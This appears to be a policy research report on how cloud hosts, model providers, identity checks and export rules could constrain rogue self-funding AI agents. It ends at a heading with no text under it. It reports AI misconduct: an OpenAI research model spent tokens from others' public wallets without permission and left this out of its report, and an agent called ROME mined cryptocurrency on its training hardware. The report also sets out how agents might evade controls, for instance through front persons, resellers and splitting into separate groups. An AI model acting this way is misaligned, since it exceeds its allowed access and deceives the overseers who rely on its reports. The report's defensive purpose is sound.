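# Physical-World Chokepoints for Autonomous AI Economic Actors

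## What an autonomous AI would need from the physical world

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing websites, writing and running code, sending messages and operating other software. An autonomous economic actor is an AI agent that earns, holds and spends money to keep itself running, without a human directing it. Although it would consist only of software, it would depend on things that other people own and can withhold. It would need computers, a building to house them, electricity, and sellers willing to accept its money. If it dealt in goods, it would also need a carrier and a warehouse willing to take them. These dependencies matter most if the agent goes rogue, meaning that it acts against the wishes of its developer, operator or owner. The developer may then be unable to shut it down, and the firms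 that rent the agent its servers and move its money may be the only ones who can still intervene.

Agents that shop for a user are much more familiar than autonomous economic actors. A person who asks an assistant to book a flight lets it use their card, account and name. The bank has already identified that customer, the airline's contract is with them, and they can stop the buying by cancelling the card. The customer also pays for the agent's computing. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes these costs for users of OpenClaw, an agent system that wakes at set intervals, looks for work and does it. Each waking costs money, and an agent left on overnight can run up a large bill. An autonomous economic actor would pay that bill itself, so nobody could stop it by withholding money, and nobody would review the bill and question what it had been doing.

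### Machines, money, identity, goods and hands

Every agent needs computers and electricity. Its language model runs on specialised processors, and an ordinary server holds its code, memory and account keys. Few agents would own this hardware. They would rent servers, and many would pay the model's developer for access to the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price of one of the strongest public models as $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. If the developer keeps the model's files private, an agent can copy the code that calls the model but not the model itself, so all the agent's copies remain customers of that developer.

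An autonomous AI also needs a means of payment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026), a paper on how agents might come to support themselves, predicts that such agents will rely on cryptocurrency because they have no personal identity to show a bank. A human or an AI can control the funds in a cryptographic wallet by holding its key. But the funds are useful only if suppliers accept them or someone will exchange them for bank money.

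An autonomous AI would find it hard to do without a legal identity. As Qu and colleagues note, legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. They hold developers, deployers or operators liable instead. An agent that wanted a company, a lease or a verified seller's account would need a person or an existing firm to obtain it on the agent's behalf. A front person is a human who lends an identity, address, account or body to a hidden principal.

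Moving and storing goods takes vehicles, warehouses and paperwork. Many steps also need a person, for example to sign for a parcel, swap a broken disk or turn up at an office. Agents can already hire people for such tasks through online marketplaces.

An agent needs some of these more than others. Every agent needs a machine to run on, and any agent that buys its computing needs a means of payment. But an agent that sells only text or code may never ship a parcel or hire a driver, and it might get by without a legal identity as long as its suppliers and customers don't ask for one. Defenders therefore have the most physical chokepoints to use when an agent does physical business, and the fewest when it trades files for digital money.

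### When a dependency is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a dependency with few suppliers and no close substitute, where someone can see the activity and refuse it. The firm or authority that can refuse, freeze or remove a user there is the gatekeeper. Four conditions have to hold:

- There are few gatekeepers. If thousands of firms sell the same service, a ban has to reach all of them.
- The agent has no close substitute. Otherwise the blocked activity moves to another supplier, route or country, an effect known as displacement.
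- The gatekeeper can see the activity, and can tell it apart from what ordinary customers do.
- The gatekeeper is both able and willing to refuse.

An AI agent depends completely on electricity, but this gives the utility little control over it. A data centre cannot run for long without its grid connection, and there may be only one utility to supply it. However, the utility measures only the total load, so it cannot tell which of thousands of rented servers an agent is using, and it could cut off the agent only by cutting off everyone else in the building. Cryptographic wallets are easier to monitor, because anyone can read the transactions on many blockchains, but nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level. Even a company that could cut off an agent may be unwilling to. Some firms, known as bulletproof hosts, rent out servers and ignore or resist complaints about abuse, which is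 what their customers pay them for.

Where the conditions do hold, control may have any of four effects on the actor. It may stop the actor, cap its scale (for instance, if a host allows each new customer only a few machines), raise its costs, or expose it, so that someone else, such as a bank, the police or the developer, learns that the agent exists and where. A control can fail at one of these and do well at another. For example, a server company may run an identity check, often called KYC for "know your customer", to verify who a customer is before or during service. An agent with a front person may pass, but the check still has effects that a count of stopped agents would miss. The front person wants to be paid, can lend only so many accounts before the company notices, and leaves a name that investigators can follow later.

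### The four levels and the break-even condition

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign if it works without real-time human oversight, gets and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts its methods when conditions change. They define four levels of self-sovereignty. An "instance" in the table is one running copy of the agent.

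| Level | What the agent can do | What can still end it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks using accounts, computers and money that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor stops the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds and spends its own funds, and its revenue covers its running costs | The host shuts down the instance, whatever the balance in the wallet |
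| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts new instances and passes them its keys, policies and memory | Hosts remove instances faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Tests and installs changes to its own strategy, tools and code when platforms change their rules | No single administrator controls it; removals would have to outpace an agent that adapts to them |

Level 2 is the one that Qu and colleagues themselves mark as having a "choke point". The agent has money, but it runs in one place, behind one account. What takes an agent up to that level is a break-even condition. Over some period, such as a week, expected revenue E[R] must at least equal operating cost:

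E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The five costs are running the model, using outside tools and paid interfaces, renting servers and storage, paying cryptocurrency transaction fees, and paying for failed attempts.

Two figures cited in the paper indicate the size of the problem. The model maker MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about one dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $168 for a week of continuous use. One developer reported on LinkedIn that an agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. An agent with both that cost and that revenue would have about $32 left for tools, servers, fees and mistakes. However, the figures come from different systems, and no one has shown that a single agent had both. The $200 is also self-reported, with no costs listed, and it came through a platform that could have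 closed the account.

The five costs don't include wages, warehouses or trucks. Qu and colleagues define these agents as acting through digital interfaces, so their physical needs enter the calculation mainly as the cost of servers. An agent that sold goods would have more costs on the right-hand side of the inequality, and each would mean another supplier that could refuse to serve it. The inequality also assumes that the agent pays for what it uses, which a rogue agent might not do.

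### The race between starts and removals

The paper's condition for Level 3 is λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new instances must start faster than others remove existing ones. This can be modeled as a birth-death process, a standard probability model of populations whose members multiply and die at random. Suppose each running instance starts new ones at an average rate of λ per week, hosts remove each running instance at an average rate of μ per week, both rates stay constant, and each instance's fate is independent of the others'. The expected number of instances is then multiplied by e^(λ−μ) each week. The rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and do not describe any real agent.

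If each instance starts 0.5 new ones a week and the removal rate is 0.7 a week, the expected population changes by a factor of e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, each week, which is an 18% decline. Every line of copies descended from a single instance eventually dies out, after about two and a half weeks on average. Even if the agent begins with ten instances, there is about a 95% chance that all of them and their descendants are gone within 20 weeks.

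Now let the removal rate fall to 0.4. The factor becomes e^(0.1), and the expected population grows by 10.5% a week. It would be natural to conclude that the agent has won, but most lines that start from one instance still die out. To see why, let q be the probability that a single instance's line eventually disappears. The next thing to happen to that instance is either a removal, with probability 0.4/0.9, or a new start, with probability 0.5/0.9. After a removal the line is gone. After a start there are two instances, and both of their lines must disappear, which has probability q². So

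q = 0.4/0.9 + (0.5/0.9)q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 0.8. When starts outpace removals, the smaller solution is correct, and in general it equals μ/λ. A lone instance therefore has only a one-in-five chance of founding a lasting line. For ten independent instances, the chance that every line dies out is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. Removing an instance early is far more effective than removing one late, because it may end the whole line while the line is still small. After a year, the expected number of descendants of one instance is about 180, but this average combines a four-in-five chance of none with a one-in-five chance of a population averaging about 900.

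Checks on new customers can also shrink the population of instances, because they lower λ, the rate of starts. If removals stay at 0.4 and tighter checks bring starts down from 0.5 to 0.3, the population shrinks instead of growing, with no additional takedowns (removals of a server, account or service after somebody finds abuse). Costs limit λ as well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that starting an instance costs $100 in deposits, fees and borrowed identities. An instance with a weekly surplus of $50 can then pay for at most one start every two weeks. With a removal rate of 0.7, it would need a surplus of more than $70 a week for the population to grow. An agent may therefore pass the break-even test while its population shrinks, because breaking even leaves no money for copies.

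Qu and colleagues address the objection that cloud companies, platforms and governments will simply prevent all this. They argue that agents can spread across providers and jurisdictions and fund themselves from wallets, so that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence". The model partly supports this. When removals outpace starts, every existing line ends, but the population never settles at zero if people keep launching new agents. With one new launch a week, 0.5 starts and 0.7 removals, the expected number levels off at 1/(0.7 − 0.5), or five instances. If hosts double the removal rate to 1.4, it levels off at about 1.1. Control can therefore reduce prevalence a lot, which is a large part of what a defender wants. Qu and colleagues also argue that a few agents could still do harm out of proportion to their number, as early malware and botnets did. This is a fair point about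 agents whose damage does not depend on scale, but it is weaker for those that need many copies or much money to do anything serious.

The model's two main assumptions are doubtful, and they err in opposite directions. It treats removals as independent, but a single ban can end all ten instances at one host, so the model understates the defender's advantage. It also holds rates constant, which may overstate that advantage, because a Level 4 agent would change its behaviour after each removal and μ might fall as a result. Estimating how fast real gatekeepers find and remove unwanted customers, and how quickly those customers come back, requires evidence about hosts and their abusers.

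### How close existing systems are

The most literal attempt at a self-funding agent is Automaton, an open-source template from a project called Conway that drew attention in February 2026. Its code tracks its wallet balance alongside its list of tasks. The agent cuts its spending when the balance runs low and stops when it reaches zero. Conway also set out to sell such agents servers and model use directly, for stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the US dollar), without a human opening an account. The builder announced an AI that earns its existence, improves itself and replicates, which would put it at Level 4. Christopher wrote more cautiously that whether the computing service delivers at any meaningful scale was "yet to be verified".

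Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also objected to the project, arguing that agents of this sort lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI and that Ethereum should supply guardrails. The developer Nader Dabit replied that the field has usually advanced by releasing strange things before anyone understood their use. Christopher would like to see more such experiments, in controlled settings.

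In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could operate with economic autonomy over extended periods, and said that no fully self-sovereign agents existed. The best-known partial case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. But most agents of that type depend on a single source of income, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies called meme coins, and a change in one platform's policy could end it. Christopher describes Automaton's design but gives no earnings figures. To show that an agent had reached Level 2 and covered its own costs, someone would have to publish its revenue alongside all five costs over months, and show that no human was adding money to its wallet.

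There is better evidence on whether agents can do work that people pay for. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on Upwork, who took a median of 11.5 hours to complete them. The median price was $200 and the mean was $632.60. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work acceptable.

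Qu and colleagues cite a rate of 2.5%, the best at the index's launch, as a reason to think self-funding is some way off, but that figure is out of date. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for the best agent, which ran Anthropic's Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that on November 9 Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against about 21% for the next best models in the company's comparison.

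These rates allow a rough estimate of profit and loss. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If its successes had been spread evenly over cheap and expensive jobs, it would have earned about $100 per attempt (15.8% of $632.60). That is less than the $150 limit, though many attempts may not have used the full amount. On the same assumption, the newest model, at 41.3%, would earn about $261. At the launch, however, Scale AI credited the best agent with $1,720 out of $143,991 in project value, or 1.2% of the money for 2.5% of the projects, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. If the newest model's successes are skewed to the same degree, it would earn about $125 per attempt rather than $261. An agent with today's best model would be somewhere near break-even on this work, but whether it made a profit would depend on costs that nobody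 has published in full.

The index covers only work that someone has already found, described and handed over, and it leaves out projects that involve physical labour or direct contact with clients. A freelancer also has to win the job, answer questions and get paid. An agent that failed on more than half its commissions would collect bad reviews, and the marketplace might remove it. It may not know which jobs it had failed. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output, and that an automated judge, set up to match human verdicts on earlier models, overstated the success of two newer ones by a factor of two to three. Steady employment looks harder still. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

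An agent can also get resources by taking them. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes an agent called ROME that, without being told to, mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for its own training. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a better documented case. On June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app that it had to get running on a test version of Ethereum, which charges fees in test tokens with little real-world value. The model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend anything. After trying and failing to get free tokens, it searched 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public, found one with enough tokens and paid the fees from it.

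The sums were trivial, and the agent was finishing a job that people had given it rather than trying to support itself, so it was not an autonomous economic actor. The case is still relevant because a lack of funds should have stopped the work, but the agent looked for someone else's money and spent it. In the logs, the agent considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. It left the spending out of its final report.

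OpenAI found the incident on September 25 while auditing earlier runs. It has since cut off internet access in similar tests and extended its monitoring to all model activity. Because the company had the logs all along, the activity was visible from the first day under the third condition for a chokepoint, but nobody looked for 13 weeks.

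## Renting computers and checking who rents them

OpenAI had logs of its agent's spending because the model ran on the company's systems. An agent that left its developer's systems would need somewhere else to run. It could run its own copy of a language model or call one that a company runs.

### Its own copy or a company's model

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough graphics processors can run the model. An agent that wanted its own copy would therefore need either an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, or a stolen copy of a private model. Once the copy was running, no model company could read the agent's requests or cut it off. The main gatekeeper left would be the firm that rents out the processors.

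An agent that calls a company's model can be a small program that holds the agent's instructions, memory and keys and runs on the cheapest kind of rented server. Whenever the agent has to decide something, the program sends text to the model company, which runs the model, returns an answer and charges by the token. This makes the model company a second gatekeeper, and one better placed than the host to detect an unsupervised agent. The host can see that a machine is busy and how much traffic it sends, but it does not normally look inside. The model company receives every instruction and produces every answer, so it can search them for signs that nobody is supervising the agent, and it can suspend the account.

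A rogue agent is hard to tell from a customer's agent. Many people leave agents running overnight, and those agents also check balances, buy services and retry failed jobs.

The choice between the two also affects whether agents can start new instances faster than defenders remove them. A light program costs almost nothing to copy, so it could start new instances quickly, but the model company could shut them all down at once if it could link their accounts. Agents that run their own model would multiply more slowly because each new server is expensive, but a defender would have to find the servers host by host.

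A model company is a chokepoint only if the agent has no close substitute for the company's model. Some hosts run open-weight models and sell access by the token, so a light program can use one without renting a graphics processor or dealing with the model's developer. This is already a large business. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, in which open models accounted for about a third of all tokens in late 2025. OpenRouter's customers are people who want to switch between models, so the share in the wider market may be quite different.

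The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, estimated that open models trail the best private ones by four to eight months. If the same lag applied to the freelance work in the Remote Labor Index, an open model would match Anthropic's July 2026 score between November 2026 and March 2027, and its much higher November score between March and July 2027. Open models may well trail by more on long jobs than on short questions, which would make a ban by a model company effective for longer. Even so, a company that bans an agent today cannot count on the ban keeping the agent from today's level of ability for much more than a year.

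### What a server costs

The standard unit of rented AI computing is a server with eight graphics processors. At an illustrative price of $2.50 per processor-hour, and with 730 hours in an average month, one server costs

2.50 × 8 × 730 = $14,600 a month.

Current prices are higher. Nvidia's H100 is an older processor that is still widely rented. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the newer B200, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 on November 28.

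| Processor and price | Per processor-hour | Eight processors for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative price | $2.50 | $14,600 |
| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | $16,002 |
| H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | $20,615 |
| B200, implied price | $9.52 | $55,597 |

How many processors an agent needs depends mainly on memory, because the whole model has to fit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a server of eight has 640. With weights stored at one byte per parameter (the parameters are the numbers in the file), a model needs about one gigabyte per billion parameters, plus working space. The open models that Liu and colleagues tested in January 2026 ranged from 27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. At the completed-rental price:

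- Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, with 27 billion, fits on a single H100, for about $2,000 a month.
- MiniMax-M2.1, with 230 billion, needs four, for about $8,000.
- Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7, with 358 billion, fits on one full server, for about $16,000.
- Moonshot's Kimi K2, with 1,000 billion, needs two servers, for about $32,000. If the weights are compressed to half a byte each, at some possible loss of quality, it fits on one.

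The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their private models, but an agent that stole one with ten trillion parameters would need at least 16 H100 servers just to hold the weights. Renting them would cost about $256,000 a month. At that size, an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second would be borderline for passing data between the servers.

To break even on the $16,000 monthly server rental alone, an agent would need 80 accepted freelance jobs a month at the Remote Labor Index's median price of $200, or about 25 at the mean price of $632.60. It would have to win that work with an open model.

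A single agent has little financial reason to run its own copy of a model, because calling a hosted one is much cheaper. MiniMax puts the cost of its M2.5 model at about a dollar an hour, or $730 for a month of continuous use. Renting four H100s to run a model the size of M2.1 costs about eleven times as much. A group of a dozen or more agents might save money by sharing a copy, if four processors could keep up with all of them. They would also escape the model company's monitoring, which may matter more to a rogue group than the saving.

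Prices in 2026 have further favoured buying tokens over renting processors. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that processor rents rose over the year while token prices plunged because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. This helps defenders to the extent that it draws agents towards services where a company can see their requests. The rise in rents may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks, which would give sellers more reason to accept customers they have doubts about, though EconoTimes reported that H100 and B200 prices were still rising in the last week of November.

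### Who rents out processors and what they ask

Large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out graphics processors, as do specialist firms known as neoclouds. The sample behind the advertised H100 price contained 36 listings from 34 providers. The total number of providers for this one processor model may be higher, since a price survey may not include every seller.

Some renters also pass their capacity on to others. According to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, AI startups that committed to more servers than they can use are quietly looking for others to take them. The data centre may have checked the startup but know nothing about whoever ends up using the machines. To reach that user, a rule would have to cover resellers as well as data centre owners.

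The number of sellers does not show how much capacity each one has, and the two matter to a defender for different reasons. Limiting how large a rogue agent can grow may only require the few biggest owners to check their customers, because they own most of the processors. Keeping the agent from renting even one server requires every seller to check, including the smallest firms and the resellers. A market with three very large firms and thirty small ones could therefore be a good chokepoint for limiting an agent's growth but a poor one for denying it any server at all.

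The lightest sign-up checks require only an email address and a payment card. A bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity, but the provider learns only that the card worked. Many providers also require a phone number and limit how much a new account can rent, raising the limit after some months of paid bills. They do this mostly to avoid fraud and unpaid bills, but these measures would also slow a rogue agent. Stricter checks involve an identity document or a company's registration papers, sometimes with a live comparison of the customer's face to the document. For large orders, a provider will usually want a signed contract and evidence that the customer can pay, so a salesperson talks to someone representing the customer.

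An agent with stolen card details would pass the lightest of these checks until the cardholder complained. A document check would force it to forge papers or find a front person. In a contract negotiation, the front person would face questions about what the company does and why it needs the machines. Checks get stricter roughly as orders get larger, so they do much more to limit how many machines an agent can rent than to stop it from renting the first one.

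### How identity rules for computing would work

The most direct model for a legal requirement is the identity checks banks already run on their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers, and foreign firms reselling their services, to run a customer identification programme. Providers and resellers would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, identify the account's ultimate owners, and verify the identity of foreign customers. They would keep the records for two years after an account closed and certify to the department each year that the programme was working. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

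Had such a rule applied to a rogue agent, the identification requirement would have been more useful than the reporting requirement. A provider cannot know which customers are foreign without checking all of them to some extent, so the agent would have had to present some identity. The reporting requirement applies only when a customer trains a model, so an agent that rented a server to run an existing model would never have triggered it.

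*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on training, and proposes that governments be able to halt dangerous training runs worldwide. Its plan has eleven mechanisms, including identity checks on computing buyers, a registry of chips, a record of who has held each chip, and production limits. The paper compares checks before a sale to payroll tax, which employers withhold before anyone can avoid it, and later inspections of usage logs to a tax audit. Using both is sensible because a buyer who gets past the check still leaves a record for the audit.

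The thresholds that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite from regulatory proposals are far above anything a small rogue agent would rent. One is a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take about 100,000 H100s at the precision commonly used for training. Another is a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which would take a server with eight H100s about 40 years at full speed. These thresholds are reasonable for catching the developer of a dangerous new model, but catching an agent running an old one would require a different trigger, such as any rental of a full server for more than a few days.

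The United States now has a binding rule on remote access to processors, but it is an export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that had proposed the 2024 rule, put the new rule into force on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep restricted countries from getting around chip export limits by renting processors in data centres elsewhere. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule also applies when an existing data centre starts to serve such customers. Operators that already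 do so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers, which would cost about $1.5 million a month to rent. The rule counts capacity across data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by dividing the machines between buildings. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster highlights the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as points for companies to raise.

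The size of the threshold is only part of the problem with applying the rule to a rogue agent. The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and an agent has none. If it rented through a front person's company in a permitted country, the licence requirement would not apply however much it rented. The rule may still help indirectly, because operators need to find out who their large customers are and who owns them in order to comply. Morrison Foerster advises operators to review those checks promptly. An operator that asks every large customer these questions will also ask an agent's front company.

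None of these rules was written for software customers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between AI agents, proposes an equivalent for them called "Know Your Agent". A firm dealing with an agent would establish who operates it, which legal person stands behind it, what model and tools it uses, which accounts it may spend from and up to what limit, and what evidence connects each action to somebody's instruction. The firm would also need to know how to revoke the agent's authority, and would have to keep monitoring the agent because it can change its model or tools after the first check. The paper distinguishes capability from authority, since an agent may be able to rent a hundred servers without permission.

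"Know Your Agent" checks would help a cloud company handle agents that declare themselves. A legitimate agent could name its operator and show its spending limit, and an agent that could do neither would stand out. But a rogue agent would have a strong reason to sign up as a human customer and avoid the check. "Know Your Agent" would therefore work best in addition to ordinary identity checks, where it could clear honest agents quickly and leave staff more time for the rest.

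### What tests show about models getting computers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that measure the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. These skills include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing identity checks for financial services. The Institute's trends report tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations, covering four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it.

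The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on those 11. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at the early stages, getting computing and money, and struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and stay there. This is a problem for anyone relying on sign-up checks, which apply to the part the models were already best at.

A 60% score on separate tasks is different from the chance of completing them all in sequence. If an agent had to pass four stages in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). With ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one full success would be about 75%. Neither the equal odds at each stage nor the independence of attempts holds well in practice. The later stages were harder than the earlier ones, which lowers the first figure, and each failed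 sign-up from a similar account gives the provider another chance to notice, which lowers the second.

The tasks are also simplified versions of real ones, and the Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed at replication in real-world conditions. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Both findings concern models from 2025. Since then agents have become far better at paid freelance work, and they have probably also improved at opening accounts and setting up servers. Today's best models would probably score at least 60% on these tasks.

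Later work has moved towards the harder stages. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues added a self-replication scenario to their evaluations, in which a model has to deploy a working copy of itself on other machines under persistent threat of termination. This is closer to what an agent would face once a host had started to remove it, but it does not measure whether a real provider would have accepted the agent as a customer. To measure that, researchers would have to supervise agents trying to sign up with real providers, with the providers' consent, and publish how many succeeded and how long their accounts lasted.

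### Can anyone lock down small rentals?

People who study rogue AI disagree about how much protection these measures could give. On one view, it is fairly easy to stop agents from paying for computing, even though it is hard to stop them from committing crimes. An agent may get money by theft or fraud, but to turn it into processors, the agent has to deal with a limited number of businesses that governments can regulate. A population of agents also becomes easier to detect as it grows and does more work. And if governments ever managed to coordinate on slowing AI development, they would be controlling the world's largest users of processors, so they could surely also keep some rogue agents from getting processors.

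The opposing view is that a lockdown would have to reach everyone who rents or buys a single eight-processor server, which seems very hard. Many processors around the world are untracked, agents could get people to obtain them for them, and some countries might keep their standards low to attract business. Agents could also split into many small, separate groups, so that finding one would not lead to the others. Governments have rarely managed to eliminate insurgent groups or hacker networks completely. A slowdown might be easier to enforce on developers' projects than on the agents, because the projects have employees and offices.

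Defenders of this second view claim only that it might be difficult to shut down every rogue agent. They do not expect the agents to get 5% of the world's processors, or enough to compete with a well-funded company. They think the world could deny the agents most of the supply, and that the agents' position would get worse as governments and manufacturers took more care over new chips.

The figures support the sceptics on the first server. It costs about $16,000 a month to rent, at least 34 firms advertise the processors, and some developers are subletting theirs. The export rule starts at 95 times that size and depends on the customer's nationality. One participant in the debate had just rented three such servers, with 24 processors in total, without any identity check. This is a single anecdote about a human customer, but a lockdown would need to prevent purchases like it. To do so, a government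 would have to lower the threshold about a hundredfold, apply it to customers of every nationality, include resellers, and persuade other countries to do the same. Stopping payments for computing might be technically easy, but nobody has yet put the necessary rules in place.

The concession also looks right, and cost is much of the reason. Renting 5% of every million processors in the world would mean renting 50,000, at $100 million a month at the H100 price. Renting even the 95 servers at the export threshold would take the income from about 7,600 accepted freelance jobs a month at the median price. Any marketplace would notice a group of sellers doing that much work, and an agent that stole the money instead would have victims and banks looking for it. The provider would also want to talk to the customer and sign a contract long before the rental reached that size.

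The agents could stay under any limit per customer by splitting into a hundred groups with one server each, but they would need a hundred accounts, each with an identity that passed the provider's checks and a way to pay every month. Shared addresses, payment sources or habits could expose several accounts at once. If the groups avoided this by having nothing in common, each would have to raise its own $16,000 a month and could not easily help another that ran short. Each group could also run only models that fit on a single server, unless groups linked their servers and gave up some of their separation.

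Identity checks on customers who rent computing can keep a rogue agent small fairly well, but they are poor at preventing one from existing. The value of keeping it small depends on what a small agent can do, and open models that fit on one server are improving every few months. A threshold fixed in units of hardware will therefore allow a more capable agent each year unless regulators keep lowering it.

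Both sides of the debate assume an agent that runs its own model. An agent that uses a model hosted by a company is a light program that can run on almost any machine, so control over graphics processors barely affects it. It matters more whether the company refuses to serve it. Only a handful of companies offer the best private models, and all of them can read the agent's requests. An agent that can manage with an open model has many more sellers to try, and they don't have to be the model's developer.

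## Removing abusive customers from cloud services

Even after an agent passes the sign-up checks, the host can take away its server. Hosts regularly remove customers who send spam, run phishing sites or attack other computers, and researchers have measured how often this happens and how soon those customers return.

### From complaint to return

Removal often starts with a complaint from outside the hosting company. Someone notices an attack coming from an internet address, uses a public registry to find the company that holds the address, and writes to that company's abuse desk. Hosting companies also find some abuse themselves, for instance when a server suddenly contacts thousands of unrelated machines.

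The host's staff then have to work out whether the customer is an offender or a victim, because attackers often work from servers they have hacked. A careful host will usually forward the complaint to the customer and allow time for an answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the host can block traffic to the address, suspend the server or close the account. Blocking the address is quick, but it leaves the server and everything on it intact. A removed customer can open another account or go to another host.

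Resellers make it harder to remove abusive customers, because the company that receives the complaint may not know who is using the server. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) describes a case at MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that resold other companies' servers. A customer wrote that a server had stopped responding. MaxiDed replied that someone had blocked the server's address, supplied a new one and told the customer not to abuse it. The customer then admitted to running attack software and the control server for a network of hijacked computers, and asked for a clean installation. MaxiDed provided it and said the server would be up within minutes. It told another customer, whose server was down after complaints, to pay a $300 "abuse fee" to get it back.

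The process also depends on someone complaining. An agent that wrote blog posts or did freelance work would give strangers little reason to contact its host. Its developer would be the most likely to complain, but would first have to find out which server it was on.

### How quickly seized services return

Some of the best measurements of whether abusers return after removal come from booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks (floods of traffic that knock a website or home connection offline) for as little as a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed two waves of domain seizures by the FBI and its British and Dutch partners. The researchers had checked every active booter weekly before the seizures. They also ran the web page that police redirected the seized domains to, so they could count the visitors who still came.

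| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |

Nine of the 11 booters seized in the second wave had already come back from the first, so police were mostly targeting operators known to be persistent. The 100% return rate in the second wave therefore does not show that seizures had stopped working. The operators of those nine had also become faster at setting up, taking a median of one hour to get online after registering a new domain. Some operators had moved out of reach. US companies had registered 88% of the domains seized in the first wave but 69% of those seized in the second.

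The police mainly seized the sites' domain names and left the servers running, which helps explain why the sites returned quickly. But Vu and colleagues found that the returning sites had 80–90% fewer visitors than before, although most of the new names closely resembled the old ones. The market as a whole recovered much better. The first wave of seizures cut the worldwide volume of DDoS attacks by 20–40%, the second had little effect, and any reduction was gone within about six weeks. Many customers probably went to a competitor, since a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them.

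An agent that sold its services through its own website could expect a similar loss of customers. One that worked through a freelance marketplace could log in to the same account from a new server, and its clients might never notice. However, a booter returns after its domain is seized because its operator is a person, who is still free to buy another domain. If an agent has only one running copy, suspending the server it runs on stops the operator as well as the service.

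### What a bulletproof host depends on

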